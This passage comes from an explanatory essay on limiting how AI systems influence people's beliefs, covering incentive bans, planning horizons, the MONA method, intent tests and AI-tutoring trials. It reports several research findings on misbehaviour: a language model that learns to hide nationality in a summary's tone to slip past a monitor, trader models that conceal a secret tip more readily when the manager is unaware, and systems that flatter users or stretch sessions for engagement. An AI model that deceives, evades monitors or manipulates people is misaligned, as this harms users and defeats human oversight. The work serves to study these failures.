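The second experiment used a simulated recommender with ten types of user and ten types of article. Users who clicked became more likely to return, and users grew more interested in the topics they saw. The researchers marked users' interests as delicate but let the system build user loyalty. Every ten steps, copies of the best-scoring recommenders replaced the worst, and the new objective changed the scoring.

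Over 100 runs with different random seeds, all three ways of setting the default slowed the drift in users' interests without meaningfully reducing accuracy. They did not affect loyalty and added less than 15% to training time. Removing the incentive to influence users barely reduced accuracy because the recommender could still earn clicks by learning what they already liked.

The users' interests still drifted. Even a recommender that chose articles at random caused some drift, because the simulation assumed that people come to like what they see. An accurate recommender caused more drift, because it showed people the same topics more often.

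### A tutor with nothing to gain

None of these papers works through the case of a tutor, but the result follows in a few lines from the definitions. Let a be the lesson, Z the child's beliefs about fractions, and f(Z) the child's test score, which is the tutor's only reward. The lesson can affect the score only by changing what the child believes:

lesson → beliefs → test score

If the developer marks those beliefs as delicate, the objective becomes

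score(a) = E[f(Z_ā)]

The lesson no longer appears on the right-hand side, so every lesson gets the same score. Suppose the child gets 2 questions out of 10 right without a lesson, 8 after a good lesson, and none after a lesson that teaches adding fractions by adding the numerators and adding the denominators. Ordinary training would strongly favour the good lesson. The new objective gives a score of 2 to both lessons and to saying nothing.

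Now suppose the developer deducts 0.01 points per word to discourage rambling. The score is then 2 − 0.01 × (number of words), so the highest-scoring lesson has no words. A better default doesn't change this. If the default is a worksheet that gets the child to 5, every lesson scores 5 minus the deduction for its words, and saying nothing still scores highest.

The method therefore leaves the recommender with most of its reward but the tutor with none. A treatment adviser rewarded only for recoveries and a bridge app rewarded only for safe crossings would also lose all of theirs, since both work by changing what people decide. The loss depends on how much of the reward a system can earn without acting through the delicate state. A reward for true statements would remain, for example, but a tutor could earn it by reciting the times tables to a child who needed help with fractions.

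Under a complete incentive ban, a tutor built on a language model might still explain things if there were no penalty per word. It would already have learned to do so from the text it was first trained on, and training that gives every lesson the same score would not change that. But the score would no longer distinguish lessons that work from lessons that don't, so the tutor could not learn from its pupils' results.

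The developer could try the repair that worked for clicks and reward the tutor with the test score that a separate model predicts for each lesson. The path lesson → prediction → reward bypasses the real child, so the graphical test finds no control incentive over the child's beliefs. But if the predictions are good, training will produce much the same tutor as rewarding real test scores would. The click model predicted the behaviour of a person whom the app had not changed, whereas this model has to predict how the lesson changes the child. The tutor passes the graphical test mostly because the developer has changed its target from the child to a model of the child. This still gives some protection, because the tutor can't gain reward by exploiting a particular child's weaknesses if the model doesn't capture them.

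### Cutting only some of the paths

A developer might instead divide up the child's mind. The tutor could be free to aim at beliefs about fractions, while the child's confidence, trust in the tutor and everything else counted as delicate. If K stands for knowledge of fractions and V for the rest, the objective is

score(a) = E[f(K_a, V_ā)]

This restores only part of the incentive to teach. Suppose a plain lesson raises the test score to 6, and the same lesson with some encouragement raises it to 8 by making the child more confident. With confidence held at the default, both lessons score 6, and even a small penalty per word makes the tutor drop the encouragement. If the developer also lets the tutor try to influence confidence, the tutor has a reason to encourage the child again, but it also has a reason to flatter the child if flattery raises the score in fewer words.

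The parts of a mind also affect each other. A child who finally understands fractions may gain confidence and try harder problems. The method blocks effects that reach the delicate state indirectly as well as directly, so the tutor gets credit for the understanding but not for what the confidence adds. The more closely the parts depend on each other, the more of this useful teaching goes unrewarded.

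For the treatment adviser, it seems natural to let the system try to influence the patient's understanding of the medical facts but not what the patient cares about. Facts can change values too, as the true stories about pigs did. An effect ban on values would forbid the adviser to state such a fact. The partial incentive ban would allow it and just give the adviser no credit for the change in values, so it would reduce this adviser's helpfulness less.

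Someone still has to decide where one part ends and the next begins. *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* acknowledges that causal graphs of real situations are hard to draw, that psychological states such as beliefs are hard to observe, and that deciding what counts as delicate is a moral choice. All three tasks seem harder inside one person's mind than in the recommender experiment, where the simulation supplied interests and loyalty as separate numbers.

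### Side effects, missing evidence and the choice of default

The remaining side effects are harmless only if the delicate state is also *stable*, meaning unlikely to be harmed when nobody is trying to change it. The paper compares such a state to a puzzle box, which opens easily when pressed in the right places but stays shut if someone fumbles with it or uses it as a mallet.

The researchers hypothesize that political beliefs may be fairly stable, because most people can think for themselves and face pressure from many directions. Nobody knows how to prove this kind of stability, though one harmful example could disprove it. The conspiracy-theory experiment described earlier, in which an AI system argued people out of their beliefs, doesn't settle the question, because that system was trying to change minds.

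Side effects are most worrying when they tend to accompany reward. Suppose the articles a reader finds most interesting would also radicalise them. A news app with no incentive to radicalise anybody would still choose those articles because they are interesting.

Carroll and colleagues adapt a case from the philosopher Derek Parfit in which the same thing happens to a person's ambitions. Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, though he would dislike being one. An assistant that judges everything by the preferences Derek would have had without it gains nothing from changing his preferences. It still urges him to become a poet, because he would have wanted that without it. Derek then turns against poetry and rates his life at −10 at every step.

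The objective is also hard to measure. Measuring it requires knowing what reward the news app would earn if a reader saw the app's stories but developed the beliefs that the default would have produced, and no reader is ever in that position. The paper notes that when effects play out over several steps, experiments generally can't determine this reward. The difficulty arises when one intermediate variable affects the reward through both a permitted path and a blocked one. For instance, time spent on the app today might raise tomorrow's clicks through habit, which is permitted, and through a change in the reader's politics, which is not. An experiment that varied the time spent would change both, so it couldn't isolate the permitted effect.

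Developers can compute the quantity in a simulation, or approximate it by making further assumptions. A poor approximation may train the app to choose the wrong stories, but it still removes the incentive as long as the approximation doesn't depend on the app's own actions. A mistake here would probably make the app less useful, and could also make the side effects worse.

The default raises the baseline problem again. Carroll and colleagues object that if a system judges its actions by the preferences people would have had anyway, it gives up on helping them improve those preferences. Using people's initial preferences instead can be worse. A therapy chatbot that kept judging its actions by a client's original outlook might encourage unhealthy thoughts that the client would later have questioned.

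### Planning less far ahead

A simpler way to weaken the incentive is to shorten the *planning horizon*, which is how far ahead training counts the rewards that follow from an action. Converting Bob to conspiracy theories is rewarded only from the third showing onward, so a system trained with a two-step horizon has no incentive to do it. Carroll and colleagues also consider cases where a person can move from one state to another but can't return. They prove that if the average reward after the change is higher than the best average without it, making the change is always optimal when the horizon is long enough.

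With clickbait, by contrast, looking further ahead can prevent the influence. Clickbait raises engagement at first, but users become disillusioned with the recommendations and then engage less. Suppose a trusting user gives 3 points for clickbait and 2 for an ordinary article, and a disillusioned user gives 1 point for anything. A system that counts only the next step always chooses clickbait. A system that looks two steps ahead gets 3 + 1 = 4 if it starts with clickbait and 2 + 3 = 5 if it saves clickbait for second, so it starts with the ordinary article. If it makes a new two-step plan at every step, it postpones the clickbait each time and never shows it. Carroll and colleagues report that avoiding clickbait was one of YouTube's reasons for exploring longer horizons.

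No single horizon removes every incentive to influence people, and short horizons also limit what the tutor can learn. If a concept takes ten lessons to teach, a system that counts only one step's results can't learn to plan those lessons from the results at the end.

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, try to keep some long-term planning while training on one step at a time. After each action, an overseer scores how useful the action seems likely to be later, without waiting to see what happens. For example, a teacher might rate each of the tutor's explanations on how well it is likely to prepare the child for next week. The paper proves that this removes the control incentive over later states and rewards. The tutor would gain nothing from how the child turned out next week, but it could still learn to give explanations that a good teacher expects to work.

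In one test, a language model summarised loan applications and then decided from its own summaries whether to accept them. It was supposed to ignore nationality, and a monitor penalised any mention of it. The researchers built the data so that nationality always predicted the right answer, while the applicant's cash flow predicted it only 70% of the time. Under ordinary training, the model learned to encode nationality in the summary's tone, describing the same finances more critically for an English applicant than for a Welsh one. With MONA it didn't learn this, and it scored about as well as possible without using nationality. The test didn't involve influencing anyone's beliefs, but it shows that one-step training can remove the incentive to set up a later gain.

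The hidden signals came back when the researchers based the overseer's score on decisions made by a frozen copy of the model. For the tutor, this suggests that the teacher has to rate explanations before seeing the child's results, and so without the most direct evidence of whether a lesson worked. The tutor would also miss any explanation that works for reasons teachers don't foresee. Farquhar and colleagues think MONA would probably also have missed a famous move by the Go program AlphaGo that looked like a blunder to experts but turned out to be brilliant.

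MONA doesn't prevent harm that takes only one step. A chatbot can still earn approval by telling a user what they want to hear, and a tutor could still gain by making a poor explanation look good to the teacher. The researchers advised against using MONA on early 2025 systems because they thought those systems' risks were too limited to justify the loss in performance.

### Testing what a trained model aims at

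A diagram describes the incentives that training creates, but a developer also needs to know what the finished system is trying to achieve. *The Reasons that Agents Act* offers a test of intent. An agent intended an outcome if some other action would become just as good for the agent once it was guaranteed to bring about the same outcome. Suppose a man burns down his garage for the insurance money and destroys a neighbour's car. If he were sure of getting the money anyway, he would leave the garage alone, so he intended to get the money. If the car were certain to burn anyway, he would still start the fire, so he didn't intend to destroy it. The paper proves that a system can intend an outcome only if the diagram has the same kind of path that a control incentive requires.

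The researchers tried this on the language model GPT-4 by telling it that an outcome had already happened and checking whether its behaviour changed. When a user asked about chewing aspirin for a suspected heart attack, the model told them to call for help and not to treat themselves. It recommended the aspirin once the user added that an ambulance was on its way. By this test, the model had intended to get the user an ambulance.

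The test can also give a wrong result. GPT-4 translated instructions for making an explosive, but refused when the user added that they already knew how to make it. Taken literally, the test implies that GPT-4 had intended the user to learn how to make the explosive. More likely, the extra sentence made the request look more dangerous.

A developer could test the tutor by telling it that the child already understands fractions. If the tutor then stopped explaining, it would have been aiming at the child's understanding. A tutor that kept explaining would show no such aim, but it would also be a worse tutor.

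Shkolnikov (2026), in *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, applied a similar idea to deception in two open-weight models, Gemma 4 and Qwen 3.6. Each model played an automated trader that had used a secret tip and had to say whether it had received one. Shkolnikov varied whether the prompt said the trader's manager already knew about the tip, and measured how strongly each model favoured the false answer before it produced any text. When the manager didn't know, this preference was 33 percentage points higher in Gemma and 13 points higher in Qwen.

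That is some evidence that the models' answers depended on whether they could mislead someone. But the differences were 59 and 25 points when the question was phrased positively, and only 8 and 1 when it was phrased negatively. If a regulator used only one phrasing, their conclusion about Qwen could depend heavily on which one they chose.

*When Do Large Language Models Exhibit Unsolicited Deception?* (2025) uses a different check. It changes the order of turns so that a model's message can no longer affect another agent's decision. A misleading message then brings no immediate benefit, so a model that deceives for advantage should deceive less often.

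A single false statement is much weaker evidence than either comparison. Language models usually pick their words partly at random, so they sometimes give an answer to which they assign a lower probability. In another of Shkolnikov's experiments, the models answered questions about a record they had just seen. In the cases where the false answer could come up, about one answer in five was false, often even though the model gave the true answer a higher probability.

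Shkolnikov also told the trader to maximise returns. A trader following this instruction should conceal the tip more when concealment protected its profits and less when it forfeited them. With positively phrased questions, the instruction increased concealment in both cases, by 12 and 3 points respectively in Gemma and by 9 and 4 in Qwen. The result is exploratory, partly because the models may not have registered the payoffs properly, but it suggests that a language model's behaviour doesn't always follow from the goal it is given.

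An incentive diagram only shows what an ideal learner would gain from the reward. Language models also pick up habits from the text they learn from and from other training, so any incentive ban may leave some influence in place. Farquhar and colleagues express a similar reservation about MONA, which removes an incentive from training but can't guarantee that a model won't pursue the same end for another reason. An AI tutor that got no reward for gaining a child's trust might still flatter the child because it had learned to talk that way.

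## Teaching: aiming at understanding without aiming at a conclusion

An incentive ban takes away the fractions tutor's reason to try again when an explanation fails. The child can still ask a teacher or open a textbook. But Steven Byrnes worries about a case in which an AI system has worked out something that no person knows yet, so nobody else can explain it.

### The case against indifference

In *Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)*, Byrnes considers a proposal close to the incentive ban, in which an AI would give people relevant information but would not care what they ended up wanting as a result. He thinks this matches most people's intuitions about manipulation and "has a lot going for it", but rejects it.

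Byrnes thinks the most important use of advanced AI will be to work out true and important things about the world, especially about how to keep very capable AI safe, and to explain them to people. He argues that explaining something new and unintuitive takes effort, because the explainer has to notice where the listener is confused and look for a clearer way to put it. He wants an AI like a "disagreeable nerd" who keeps trying to set people straight. An AI that didn't care what anyone believed after the conversation would have no reason to make that effort, so its explanations would be worst on the subjects where people most needed good ones.

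He thinks protecting only people's desires wouldn't help, because an AI that plans how to change someone's beliefs is to some extent planning how to change what they want.

His view of what AI is for reflects his priorities. Someone who mainly wants AI to write software loses less if it explains things badly. People can also use some discoveries without understanding them. Mathematicians, for example, can rely on a proof they can't follow if a computer has checked it. But nobody has a comparable check for advice on keeping an AI safe, so people who accept such advice without understanding it are trusting the AI that gave it.

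The weakest step in the argument is the claim that an AI indifferent to what people believe will explain things badly. Such an AI could be indifferent to whether people understand, or only to which conclusion they reach. A history teacher may care a great deal whether pupils understand the arguments about what caused the First World War, and not mind at all which cause they settle on. Byrnes gives good reasons for an AI to care about understanding in this sense, but these are not reasons for it to care which conclusion people reach.

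Byrnes also declines to say whether his argument applies to language models.

### Caring about understanding but not agreement

Readers of Byrnes's essay suggested ways an AI could work to explain things without steering what people believe. One asked whether an AI could aim for people to understand the evidence and arguments it had found, without aiming for a particular conclusion. If it found strong reasons to think an AI system was unsafe, it would keep explaining until people understood those reasons. If they understood but dismissed the reasons out of prejudice, it would not try to get around the prejudice.

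This suits the treatment adviser well, because a patient can understand the facts about both treatments and reasonably choose either. A developer could reward the adviser for how well patients do on a quiz about the treatments and ignore what they choose:

advice → understanding → quiz score
understanding → choice

The advice cannot affect the reward through the choice, so the adviser has no control incentive over the choice. It still earns more reward for a clearer explanation.

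In the fractions example, understanding and agreement are almost the same thing. A child who still answers 2/5 hasn't understood why halves and thirds need a common denominator. Letting the tutor aim at understanding restores nearly all the reward that a full incentive ban removes. That seems right, because nobody wanted the ban to protect the child's freedom to believe the answer is 2/5.

It is hard to measure patients' understanding without also measuring their agreement. Suppose doctors mark the quiz and tend to assume that anyone who refuses treatment A must have missed something. The patient's choice then affects the mark, and the adviser gains by steering patients toward A. Using markers who don't know what each patient chose would reduce this problem, as would asking patients to give the best case for the treatment they rejected.

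Another reader proposed a narrower permission. The AI could influence what people believe about a question they had asked, but only *myopically*, meaning without considering the effects of their new belief. Suppose a company asks an AI to help with the document that sets out how its future models should behave. The AI may explain the relevant considerations, but it may not choose its words to steer the staff toward a particular rule. If it thinks a rule is a mistake, it can leave a note with reasons people can follow, instead of slanting its answers. The reader accepted that this limit would make the AI's help somewhat worse but thought that answering people's questions would do a huge amount of good.

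The open note matters most when people don't know what to ask. A patient who asks only about survival rates might never hear about side effects from a strictly myopic adviser. With the note, the adviser can answer the question and then add that the side effects differ a lot and may be worth asking about. The patient can see that the adviser has raised something new and is free to ignore it.

A ban on considering the consequences of a pupil's beliefs would be too strict for an AI tutor if a developer took it literally. A tutor that teaches equivalent fractions this week because they will make addition easier next week is choosing a belief to teach for its consequences. The permission to influence beliefs would have to cover goals that the pupil or a teacher has set, such as learning to add fractions by the end of term, as well as single questions.

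A third reader raised a problem for Byrnes's own picture. Someone who sincerely believes a conspiracy theory may also notice what a listener has failed to grasp, look for better ways to explain it, and want the listener to understand. This person's experience is just like that of the disagreeable nerd. If an AI is wrong about a drug and aims for people to understand the drug as it does, it will work hard to spread its mistake, whereas an indifferent AI would state the mistake once and move on. The kind of effort Byrnes describes makes a system more persuasive when it is wrong as well as when it is right.

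The objection is strongest when "understanding" includes accepting the claim. A person can understand the arguments for a flat earth and reject them, so an AI that aimed only for that kind of understanding would do less damage when it was wrong. But it would still choose which arguments to explain, and if it sincerely believed a claim, it would tend to choose the ones it found convincing. The proposal therefore works better if someone other than the AI helps decide what a person needs to understand.

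The same reader thought it also matters whether the listener wants to hear about the subject and how much is at stake. People tolerate more forceful persuasion when the consequences of not changing course are severe enough. That makes sense between friends, but the rule is uncomfortable for AI, because a system that wrongly expected a catastrophe would have the strongest excuse to push its view.

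### Teaching and indoctrination

Philosophers of education have faced an older version of this problem. In *The Language of Education* (1960), Israel Scheffler argued that teaching someone means, at some points at least, submitting to their independent judgement and their demand for reasons. Someone who indoctrinates others wants them to adopt a belief without that test. Later writers, including Harvey Siegel in *Educating Reason* (1988) and Eamonn Callan and Dylan Arena in the handbook chapter *Indoctrination* (2009), have discussed whether indoctrination differs from teaching in its content, method, intention or outcome.

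Defining indoctrination as teaching doctrines that are false or that nobody can establish, such as a political creed, gets some cases wrong. A teacher can explain such a creed along with its critics' objections and leave the pupils to judge, which is not indoctrination. A teacher can also indoctrinate pupils with the truth. If a child gives the correct answer to a fractions problem only because the teacher mocks anyone who asks why, the child has no better grounds for it than a member of a sect has for the sect's beliefs.

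Whether teaching is objectionable doesn't seem to depend only on whether it uses methods such as drilling, appeals to authority or shutting down questions. Small children learn to count by repetition, before they can assess any reasons for the order of the numbers, and hardly anyone objects. A method that looks open doesn't guarantee an open mind either. A tutor teaching a child to add 1/2 and 1/3 could ask what 1 + 1 is, then what 2 + 3 is, and then which fraction has the first answer on top and the second below. The child would answer every question correctly and still conclude that the sum is 2/5, when it is 5/6.

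Judging teachers by their intentions lets us fault that tutor if it meant to mislead the child, but not the sincere believer, who wants pupils to see the truth and may still leave them unable to doubt what they have learned. Intentions are also hard to judge in AI, since the available tests of what a language model intends can give different results when the wording changes.

Siegel judges indoctrination mainly by how the pupil ends up holding the belief. Indoctrinated people hold beliefs without regard to the evidence. Callan and Arena similarly connect indoctrination with closed-mindedness, in which attachment to a belief stops someone from fairly weighing reasons against it. But a pupil may admire a careful teacher so much that they never question anything the teacher said, and it would be unfair to call that teacher an indoctrinator. It would also be odd to clear a propagandist of indoctrination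 just because all the pupils rebelled.

These are problems if the aim is to decide whom to blame. A developer training a tutor needs to find something worth rewarding instead, and the result of the teaching is easier to observe than the intention behind it. For example, a test could show the child a worked solution that adds 1/2 and 1/3 to get 2/5, and ask whether the answer can be right. The child might notice that 2/5 is less than 1/2, so it can't be the sum. A child who can make this check no longer depends on the tutor's word and might even catch the tutor in a mistake. Rewarding the tutor when children can make such checks would encourage it to give reasons for its answers.

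### Leaving people no more mistaken than before

Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, propose a limit that also looks at results but asks about error instead of open-mindedness. They think that AI systems will inevitably influence what people want, and that developers should constrain this influence instead of trying to eliminate it. One of their five constraints concerns a person's factual beliefs, where these affect what the person wants. The system must not make them more mistaken:

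E[ℰ(bₜ₊₁)] ≤ ℰ(bₜ) for every such belief b

Here bₜ is the belief at step t, and ℰ measures how far that belief is from what the evidence supports. E means the limit applies to the expected error, so an unlucky result doesn't violate it. The constraint covers factual error but not moral disagreement, and Kanwal and Tran advise caution where good evidence is scarce. In earlier research, they found that mistaken theories can shape students' preferences about their education, and that correcting those theories changes the preferences.

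This limit allows the fractions tutor to move a child from 2/5 to 5/6, and forbids it to lead a child who had no answer, or the right one, to 2/5. It also preserves all of the treatment adviser's value, because the advice lowers patients' expected error. A common measure of error for forecasts is the *Brier score*, the square of the gap between the probability someone gives and the outcome, counted as 1 or 0. Patients who think that treatment A has a 70% chance of being right for them have an average error of 0.21. After they hear from an adviser who is right 90% of the time and adjust their beliefs correctly, their average error falls to about 0.08, even though ten patients in a hundred hear the wrong recommendation and become more mistaken.

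The harder test is a system that tells the truth selectively. Suppose a patient thinks that serious side effects are equally common with both treatments, and that an adviser who wants to sell B mentions only the true figure for A:

| | Patient's first belief | Belief after hearing about A | Truth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk with A | 10% | 20% | 20% |
| Risk with B | 10% | 10% | 30% |
| A's risk minus B's | 0 points | +10 points | −10 points |

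The patient is now exactly right about A and no more wrong about B than before. But the patient now thinks that A is the riskier treatment, when B is. The error in the comparison has doubled from 10 points to 20. The adviser has broken the rule only if the developer counts the comparison as a separate belief. It surely should count, since the patient may choose a treatment based on it. But people draw many conclusions from any one fact, and a developer can't list them all.

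Counting comparisons also creates a problem for honest advisers. The limit applies at every step, so an adviser who gave the figure for A in one message and the figure for B in the next would break it with the first message. The adviser can avoid this by giving both figures together, but a teacher often can't do the equivalent. A child who has just learned to keep the common denominator when adding may start to keep it when multiplying, and answer 1/5 × 2/5 = 2/5 instead of 2/25. A tutor that expected this mistake would have to put off the lesson on addition or teach both operations at once. A developer could apply the limit to a whole course instead of each step, but a dishonest system would then have longer to mislead people before it broke the rule.

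Some selective truths would pass no matter how carefully the developer listed the beliefs. Suppose the adviser correctly says that many patients regret the harsher treatment and just as many are glad they had it, then tells one patient's story of regret in moving detail. The listener has no false belief about how common regret is, but may well choose the milder treatment because of that story.

A reader who responded to Byrnes's essay offered a definition that covers this better, which counts cherry-picked information as manipulation if it moves someone in a direction they wouldn't have gone with the full information. Nobody can give a patient all the information in one appointment, so in practice the comparison would have to be with a fair summary, and someone would have to decide what is fair.

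Besides the error limit, Kanwal and Tran would cap how far and how fast a system may move a person's preferences away from a baseline. They suggest that in education the baseline might be a human tutor, which is a much better baseline for the fractions tutor than silence. If the tutor's encouragement makes a child as keen on maths as a good human tutor would have, none of that change counts toward the cap.

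Neither limit protects people from a system that is sincerely wrong unless something outside the system determines what counts as an error. An outside standard is easy to find for fractions but hardest to find for the new discoveries that Byrnes cares about, because people may be able to judge the system's claims only through its own explanations.

### What tutoring trials show about giving answers

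Of the many randomised trials of AI tutors, several compared tutors that give answers with tutors that withhold them. These comparisons help show what it would mean for a tutor to aim at understanding, although none of the trials tested a ban on influence.

The trial closest to the fractions example is in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026). The researchers gave adults 12 fraction problems. Some participants had the language model GPT-5 in a sidebar with each solution already loaded, so they could get it by typing "answer?". The researchers then removed the assistant without warning for three more problems. People who had used it solved 57% of these and skipped 20%, while people who had worked alone solved 74% and skipped 11%.

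Part of this gap arose because the researchers excluded people who solved fewer than 3 of the first 12 problems, and weak participants with the assistant could reach 3 by copying. This rule and a simple attention check removed 43 of the 163 people working alone but only 6 of the 191 with the assistant. Liu and colleagues therefore ran the experiment again with a short test beforehand. In the new sample of 585, the gap shrank to 6 percentage points (71% against 77%), and the difference in skipping was no longer statistically significant.

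In the second experiment, 61% of the people with the assistant said they had mainly asked for answers. They solved 65% of the final problems, while those who had asked for hints or clarifications solved 76%, about the same as people without the assistant. The groups had done similarly well on the test beforehand, but it had only three easy questions. People also chose how to use the assistant, so those who asked for hints may have been more interested in learning. The final problems came right after people lost the assistant, so nobody knows how long the effect lasts.

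A trial at a high school in Turkey assigned the two kinds of help at random. Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2024), in *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, worked with nearly a thousand maths students in grades 9 to 11. One group practised with an ordinary chat interface to the model GPT-4. Another used a version whose instructions, as Tech & Learning describes them, told it to help students find the answer without giving it away. A third had only their notes and textbook. Compared with that third group, the results were:

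| | Practice with the tutor | Exam without it |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chatbot | 48% better | 17% worse |
| Tutor told to withhold answers | 127% better | harm largely gone |

A developer who judged these tutors by practice results would have thought both were helping, but on the exam, one had done harm and the other had made little difference. The trial is good evidence that a tutor that hands out answers can leave pupils knowing less. It is weaker evidence for withholding answers, because the safer tutor's instructions also drew on teachers' advice about the problems, which may have contributed to the result.

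Asher, Cao and Carvalho (2026), in *Turning Errors into Successes*, separated the possibilities more carefully. They recruited 400 adults who couldn't write an equation for a simple fencing problem, and gave them three related practice problems. After each attempt, one group saw the correct equation. Another also saw a standard explanation, and a third saw that explanation plus a language model's account of their mistake. The fourth group talked to a language model that asked guiding questions and held back the answer for up to six replies.

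The questioning tutor led people to the right equation after 131 of their 206 mistakes, or 64%. On harder versions of the practice problems, its group scored 9 percentage points higher than the two groups that had only read explanations. The difference was 0.24 standard deviations (a measure of how widely scores are spread), although the researchers had predicted no benefit. The result only just passed the usual test of statistical significance (p = 0.048), and the group did no better on questions that went beyond what they had practised. They also spent 13.3 minutes on the session, compared with about 7 for the others, so their higher scores may have come from the tutor's questions or just from more practice.

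The group that saw only the correct equation matters for the argument about withholding, because it did about as well as the groups that got explanations. Every group also improved on the type of problem used in the entry test, with the average score rising from 15% to 64%. So seeing an answer isn't harmful in itself. In the fraction experiments, too, people without the assistant saw the correct solution whenever they made a mistake. The people who did worse had been able to get answers before trying. Asher and colleagues similarly conclude that a tutor should make sure pupils attempt a problem before they get help.

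But a tutor that withholds answers isn't necessarily a good one. Asher and colleagues also describe Oreopoulos and Low's two-year trial of one such tutor, Khanmigo, in 18 middle schools. Khanmigo raised test scores by only 0.06 to 0.08 SD a year, whereas human tutoring has averaged 0.32 SD across 36 studies. Khanmigo waited for pupils to ask for help, and they used it in only 17% of the sessions in which they made mistakes.

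Ordinary chatbots do not always harm learning, either. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, Contractor and Reyes (2026) had undergraduates study an unfamiliar topic and write an essay, with or without AI. Students who had AI scored higher on a test taken without it immediately afterwards, and a smaller gain remained a week later. The gain lasted for students who had used the AI as a tutor and faded for those who had it write for them.

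The best-known success comes from a physics course at Harvard, where Gregory Kestin and Kelly Miller led a trial with 194 students that compared a purpose-built AI tutor with a class that already used active learning. Harvard Gazette (2024) reported that students might learn up to twice as much with the tutor. The published study, *AI tutoring outperforms in-class active learning* (2025), shows that a well-designed tutor can beat good teaching in a group. But a private tutor and a class differ in so many ways that the trial provides little evidence about whether holding back answers helped.

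These trials also bear on Byrnes's claim that a good explainer has to care whether the listener understands. Asher and colleagues used an off-the-shelf model, Gemini 3.5 Flash, and didn't train it on the participants' scores, so it received no reward when a participant learned. It still noticed mistakes and asked follow-up questions, because its instructions were to guide people to the correct answer. For a language model, an instruction to help someone understand may therefore partly replace the caring that Byrnes thinks is needed. An incentive ban that covered only the rewards used in training would allow this tutor, but a ban on giving a system any goal about what people believe would prohibit it.

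However, the researchers had given the model the correct equation and an explanation of it. The model had to explain well-known mathematics to willing learners, and it still failed to resolve 36% of the mistakes. Byrnes is concerned with ideas that nobody has explained before, so a model can't have learned from examples how to explain them.

A tutor that learns from its pupils may also have an advantage. *Effective Personalized AI Tutors via LLM-Guided Reinforcement Learning* (2026) combined a chatbot with an algorithm that chose each student's next problem. The algorithm used students' conversations and code edits to estimate what they had mastered. In a trial with 770 high school students, the system raised results on an end-of-semester exam by 0.15 SD. A full incentive ban would forbid developers to train such an algorithm to increase mastery. Nobody tested the same system without that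 aim, so the trial can't show how much of the gain would disappear under a ban.

### Is it manipulation to withhold an answer?

Suppose the child asks the fractions tutor what 1/2 + 1/3 is. The tutor could give the answer, but instead it asks whether 2/5 is more or less than 1/2. It has refused a request and chosen its words for their effect on the child, which sounds a little like manipulation.

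A tutor that asks a question instead of giving the answer influences the child whichever baseline we choose. Compared with having no tutor, only the question influences the child. But if the baseline is a tutor that answers at once, withholding the answer is itself an influence, because the child would otherwise already know it.

The four features that Carroll, Chan and colleagues describe (incentive, intent, harm and covertness) are more useful here. A tutor rewarded for test results has an incentive to withhold the answer, and it has intent if it withholds the answer because it expects the child to learn more. If the trials are a guide, this probably does little harm beyond taking up the child's time. Whether it is covert depends on what the tutor tells the child. Saying "try this first, and then I'll show you" hides nothing important, but pretending not to know the answer deceives the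 child, even if the child learns just as much.

Encouragement can mislead in subtler ways. In a sample conversation from Asher and colleagues, a participant proposed a wrong equation and the tutor said they were "off to a great start" by using the variables x and y. The compliment was accurate, but a participant might easily have thought most of the equation was right. The tutor could have praised the choice of variables and said plainly that the equation was wrong.

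The error limit doesn't help much in deciding when withholding information is acceptable. A tutor that withholds an answer passes because the child is no more mistaken than before, but so does a doctor who hides a diagnosis, which most people would object to. The important difference is what each person came for. A patient who asks for a diagnosis wants to know it. A child has a tutor in order to learn to add fractions, and being told the answer to one sum does little for that. An adult who asks for the same sum while halving a recipe just wants the number, so replying with a question would be unhelpful.

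By default, language models treat most students more like the adult with the recipe. *LLM Pedagogical Behavior in AI Tutoring Interactions* (Lee and Park, 2026) classified 14,637 replies to 203 students on a university course. More than 95% explained the material or solved the problem instead of giving smaller hints. The amount of help in the replies did little to predict the students' later exam results once the researchers allowed for earlier grades and how the students talked to the model. This is a reason not to assume that withholding more help is always better.

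If a school does want a tutor to withhold answers, asking the model to do so may not be enough. *Teaching a Large Language Model Tutor to Withhold the Answer* (Pisan, 2026) reports that capable models don't do it reliably when a frustrated student presses them. Pisan's programming tutor therefore leaves the decision to a separate component that isn't a language model. For each reply, this component uses the student's record to set the maximum help the tutor may give, on an eight-level scale. A filter removes solution code, and a second language model checks risky replies.

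A school can also publish a fixed scale like this, so pupils and teachers would know that the tutor was holding something back and when it would give more help. The tutor would have less freedom, too, to withhold answers for reasons of its own.

That freedom could matter a great deal if the tutor were rewarded for the time pupils spent with it. The questioning tutor nearly doubled the length of a session, and people who used it found the session more interesting and less frustrating than people who read explanations did. A company that wanted longer sessions might therefore build a tutor that asked the same questions, and for the first few minutes nobody could tell it from a tutor designed to help pupils understand. But when a child was stuck and more questions had stopped helping, the tutor designed for understanding would explain the answer, while the one rewarded for longer sessions would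 have a reason to ask another question.

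## Persuasion by reasons, and where it shades into manipulation

On the *rational persuasion* account, influence is acceptable when it works through evidence and argument that the person can assess. If a child makes a mistake with fractions, a tutor can meet this standard by asking whether 2/5 is more or less than 1/2, which gives the child a way to see the mistake. Saying "everyone else in your class can do this" is suspect on this account, because it might get the child to change the answer without giving any reason for the new one.

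An adviser could recite good evidence to a patient who agrees only because the adviser sounds confident, in which case the evidence isn't what persuades the patient. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar et al., 2026) describes rational persuasion as succeeding only if the evidence withstands the person's scrutiny, so weaker evidence would not have persuaded them. The researchers, who work at Google DeepMind, also expect the persuader to be open about its goals.

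A rule based on this account allows much of the help that the effect and incentive bans forbid. The tutor may aim for the child to believe that the answer is 5/6, as long as the explanation is what convinces the child. The treatment adviser may recommend B and say why. The bridge app is a less clear case, because a driver who reads "the other car is going first" has a good reason to wait but no time to check whether it is true.

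Plenty of ordinary influence is neither argument nor force. People dress up for job interviews, and hardly anyone minds, although a suit worn once is poor evidence of how someone works. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018, revised 2026) warns against counting everything between argument and coercion as manipulation and then calling all manipulation wrong, which would leave argument as the only legitimate influence. An AI system limited to argument couldn't joke with a nervous patient or cheer up a discouraged child, so a rule that preserves more helpfulness has to specify what makes some influence other than argument manipulative.

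### What manipulation might add

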